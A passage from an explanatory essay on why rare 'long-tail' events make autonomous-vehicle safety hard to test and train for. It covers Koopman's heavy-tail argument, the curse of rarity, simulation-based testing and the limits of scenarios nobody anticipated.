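If there are 100 possible surprises, each occurring on average once in 100 million miles, each will appear about ten times in the billion-mile test. The chance of missing any particular one is e^(−10), so the expected rate of surprises not seen in the test falls to about one in 22 billion miles.

If there are 100,000 possible surprises and each occurs on average once in 100 billion miles, the test finds only about 1% of them. After developers fix those 1,000 or so surprises, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

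Real surprises presumably differ in rarity. Suppose five groups contribute equally to the overall rate, and each surprise recurs every 10 million miles in the first group, every 100 million in the second, and so on up to 100 billion in the fifth. A billion miles of testing would increase the average distance between surprises to 2.2 million miles. Ten billion miles would increase it to 3.9 million, which is less than twice as far.

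Koopman doesn't claim to know the real distribution, and puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his slides. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which summarises his position paper, says only that a heavy tail "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it.

Developers can get some evidence about how many rare surprises are possible from how often the same ones recur. If they recorded surprises for a billion miles without fixing any, they would log about 1,000 whether 100 or 100,000 different surprises were possible. Nearly all the entries would be repeats if there were 100 possible surprises, and nearly all would be new if there were 100,000. The Good-Turing estimate uses the same information.

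A more doubtful assumption is that each fix removes exactly one surprise. Training a detector on a fallen sofa will probably help it with a fallen armchair too. If the 100,000 surprises formed 100 families of 1,000, and one fix removed a whole family, the outcome would be the same as with 100 surprises. The argument therefore depends on how well training on one rare thing carries over to others. In the bird experiments, extra pictures of common species barely helped with rare ones, but CLIP models recognise many things they have seldom seen.

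The calculation may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that every fix works. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that retraining sometimes fails to correct a fault. He suspects this is related to end-to-end systems, which learn to drive as a single network, but says he is speculating.

A car can also respond safely to something it doesn't recognise, by slowing down or asking a remote worker for help. If it did so for 90% of surprises, the rate of unsafe ones would fall from one per 1 million miles to one per 10 million, regardless of how heavy the tail is. Koopman considers remote assistance essential for this reason, but warns that a car must first notice that it needs help, and that machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

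Waymo argues that its cars already meet challenging situations regularly, and that its crash rates would be much higher if they couldn't handle them. This is a fair reply for serious crashes. Since there were three serious crashes in 271 million miles, we can be 95% confident that the rate from all causes, including surprises nobody has seen yet, is below about one in 35 million miles. But this bound applies only to conditions like those in the data, which include no appreciable snow, and it doesn't count the many recognition failures that never lead to a crash.

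### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that it is hard to ensure safety with deep learning because safety-critical events are rare and occur in a space with very many variables. These might include the position and speed of every road user, the road layout and the weather. Even ten variables with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations.

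If one training example in a million shows a safety-critical event, a training step that uses 1,000 examples has about a 0.1% chance of including one, so nearly every step adjusts the network to ordinary driving. Measuring the frequency of such events to within 20% would take about 96 million examples, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths.

This problem would exist even if there were only one kind of dangerous event, whereas Koopman's argument depends on there being many. The problem is most severe when events are as rare in the training data as they are on the road, and when a network learns little about dangerous moments from ordinary driving. Developers can search their fleet logs for rare events and train on those more often, but this doesn't help with events they have never recorded.

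The curse of rarity also applies to problems other than recognition. An ordinary car that suddenly cuts in is dangerous even though it is easy to recognise. A sofa on the pavement is usually harmless, despite being rare.

### Making rare cases on demand

Developers can stage rare events on a test track, simulate them, or generate video of them instead of waiting to encounter them on the road. If a stroller appears in an unusual place once every million miles, recording a thousand cases would take a billion miles of driving, but a simulator can produce them without any.

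This works well for some kinds of testing. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2023) trained virtual vehicles to create dangerous situations, removing information that had no bearing on safety from the training. Mcity, the university's test facility, describes the set-up as mixed reality, with a real test car surrounded by virtual traffic. The researchers report that the method made testing thousands of times faster. At a thousandfold speed-up, 275 million miles would shrink to 275,000.

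In principle, such a test can still estimate the natural crash rate. If it makes cut-ins 1,000 times as frequent as on the road, each crash they cause counts as a thousandth of a crash. The calculation requires knowing how often cut-ins naturally occur, and nobody knows the natural frequency of an object that has never appeared in the data. The test also mainly evaluates driving decisions. A real camera can't see a virtual car, so the software presumably has to supply some of what perception would normally detect.

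It is harder to tell whether the benefit of training on artificial cases carries over to real roads. The detection results for VERIA, which adds generated objects to camera and lidar data, are encouraging because the tests used recordings of real driving. But in Qu and Xie's experiment, training on pasted objects hardly helped CLIP with objects that were part of the scene. A detector might similarly learn what a simulator's strollers look like without getting much better at detecting real ones.

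Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes using generative AI to turn rare failures into targeted training. Mobileye sells driving systems, so this is a company's account of its own product. Direct evidence that artificial training cases reduce recognition failures on public roads is hard to find.

A convincing test would still need real encounters, though fewer than training does. Developers could train one detector with artificial strollers and another without, then compare them on 100 real ones. Each detector's success rate would be uncertain by at most about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a large improvement. If an object is met once in a million miles, collecting 100 encounters would take 100 million miles.

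### Cases that nobody thought of

Koopman mainly objects that simulation and test tracks only test things somebody has thought of. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add that repeating the same simulations until the software passes them removes only the faults those simulations can find. Software engineers call this the pesticide paradox, after insects that survive repeated treatment.

A simulator can partly avoid this limit by combining familiar things at random. A list of 1,000 objects gives 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, far more than anyone could write down. But people still have to add each object to the list and decide what the car should do in each scene, and the right response can depend on a small detail. In Koopman's example, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear,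 but if the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it.

The missing case can also be an ordinary object in a setting that the developers overlooked. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The training data had apparently left out rain and construction zones, two settings where people often wear it. The developers would have known that yellow raincoats exist, but someone had to realise that they could affect detection.

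A 2026 recall also involved construction zones. Waymo's cars had driven past ramp-closure signs in multiple incidents, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The cars may have failed to recognise the signs, or they may have recognised them and responded wrongly. Even if recognition failed, a shortage of training examples is only one possible reason.
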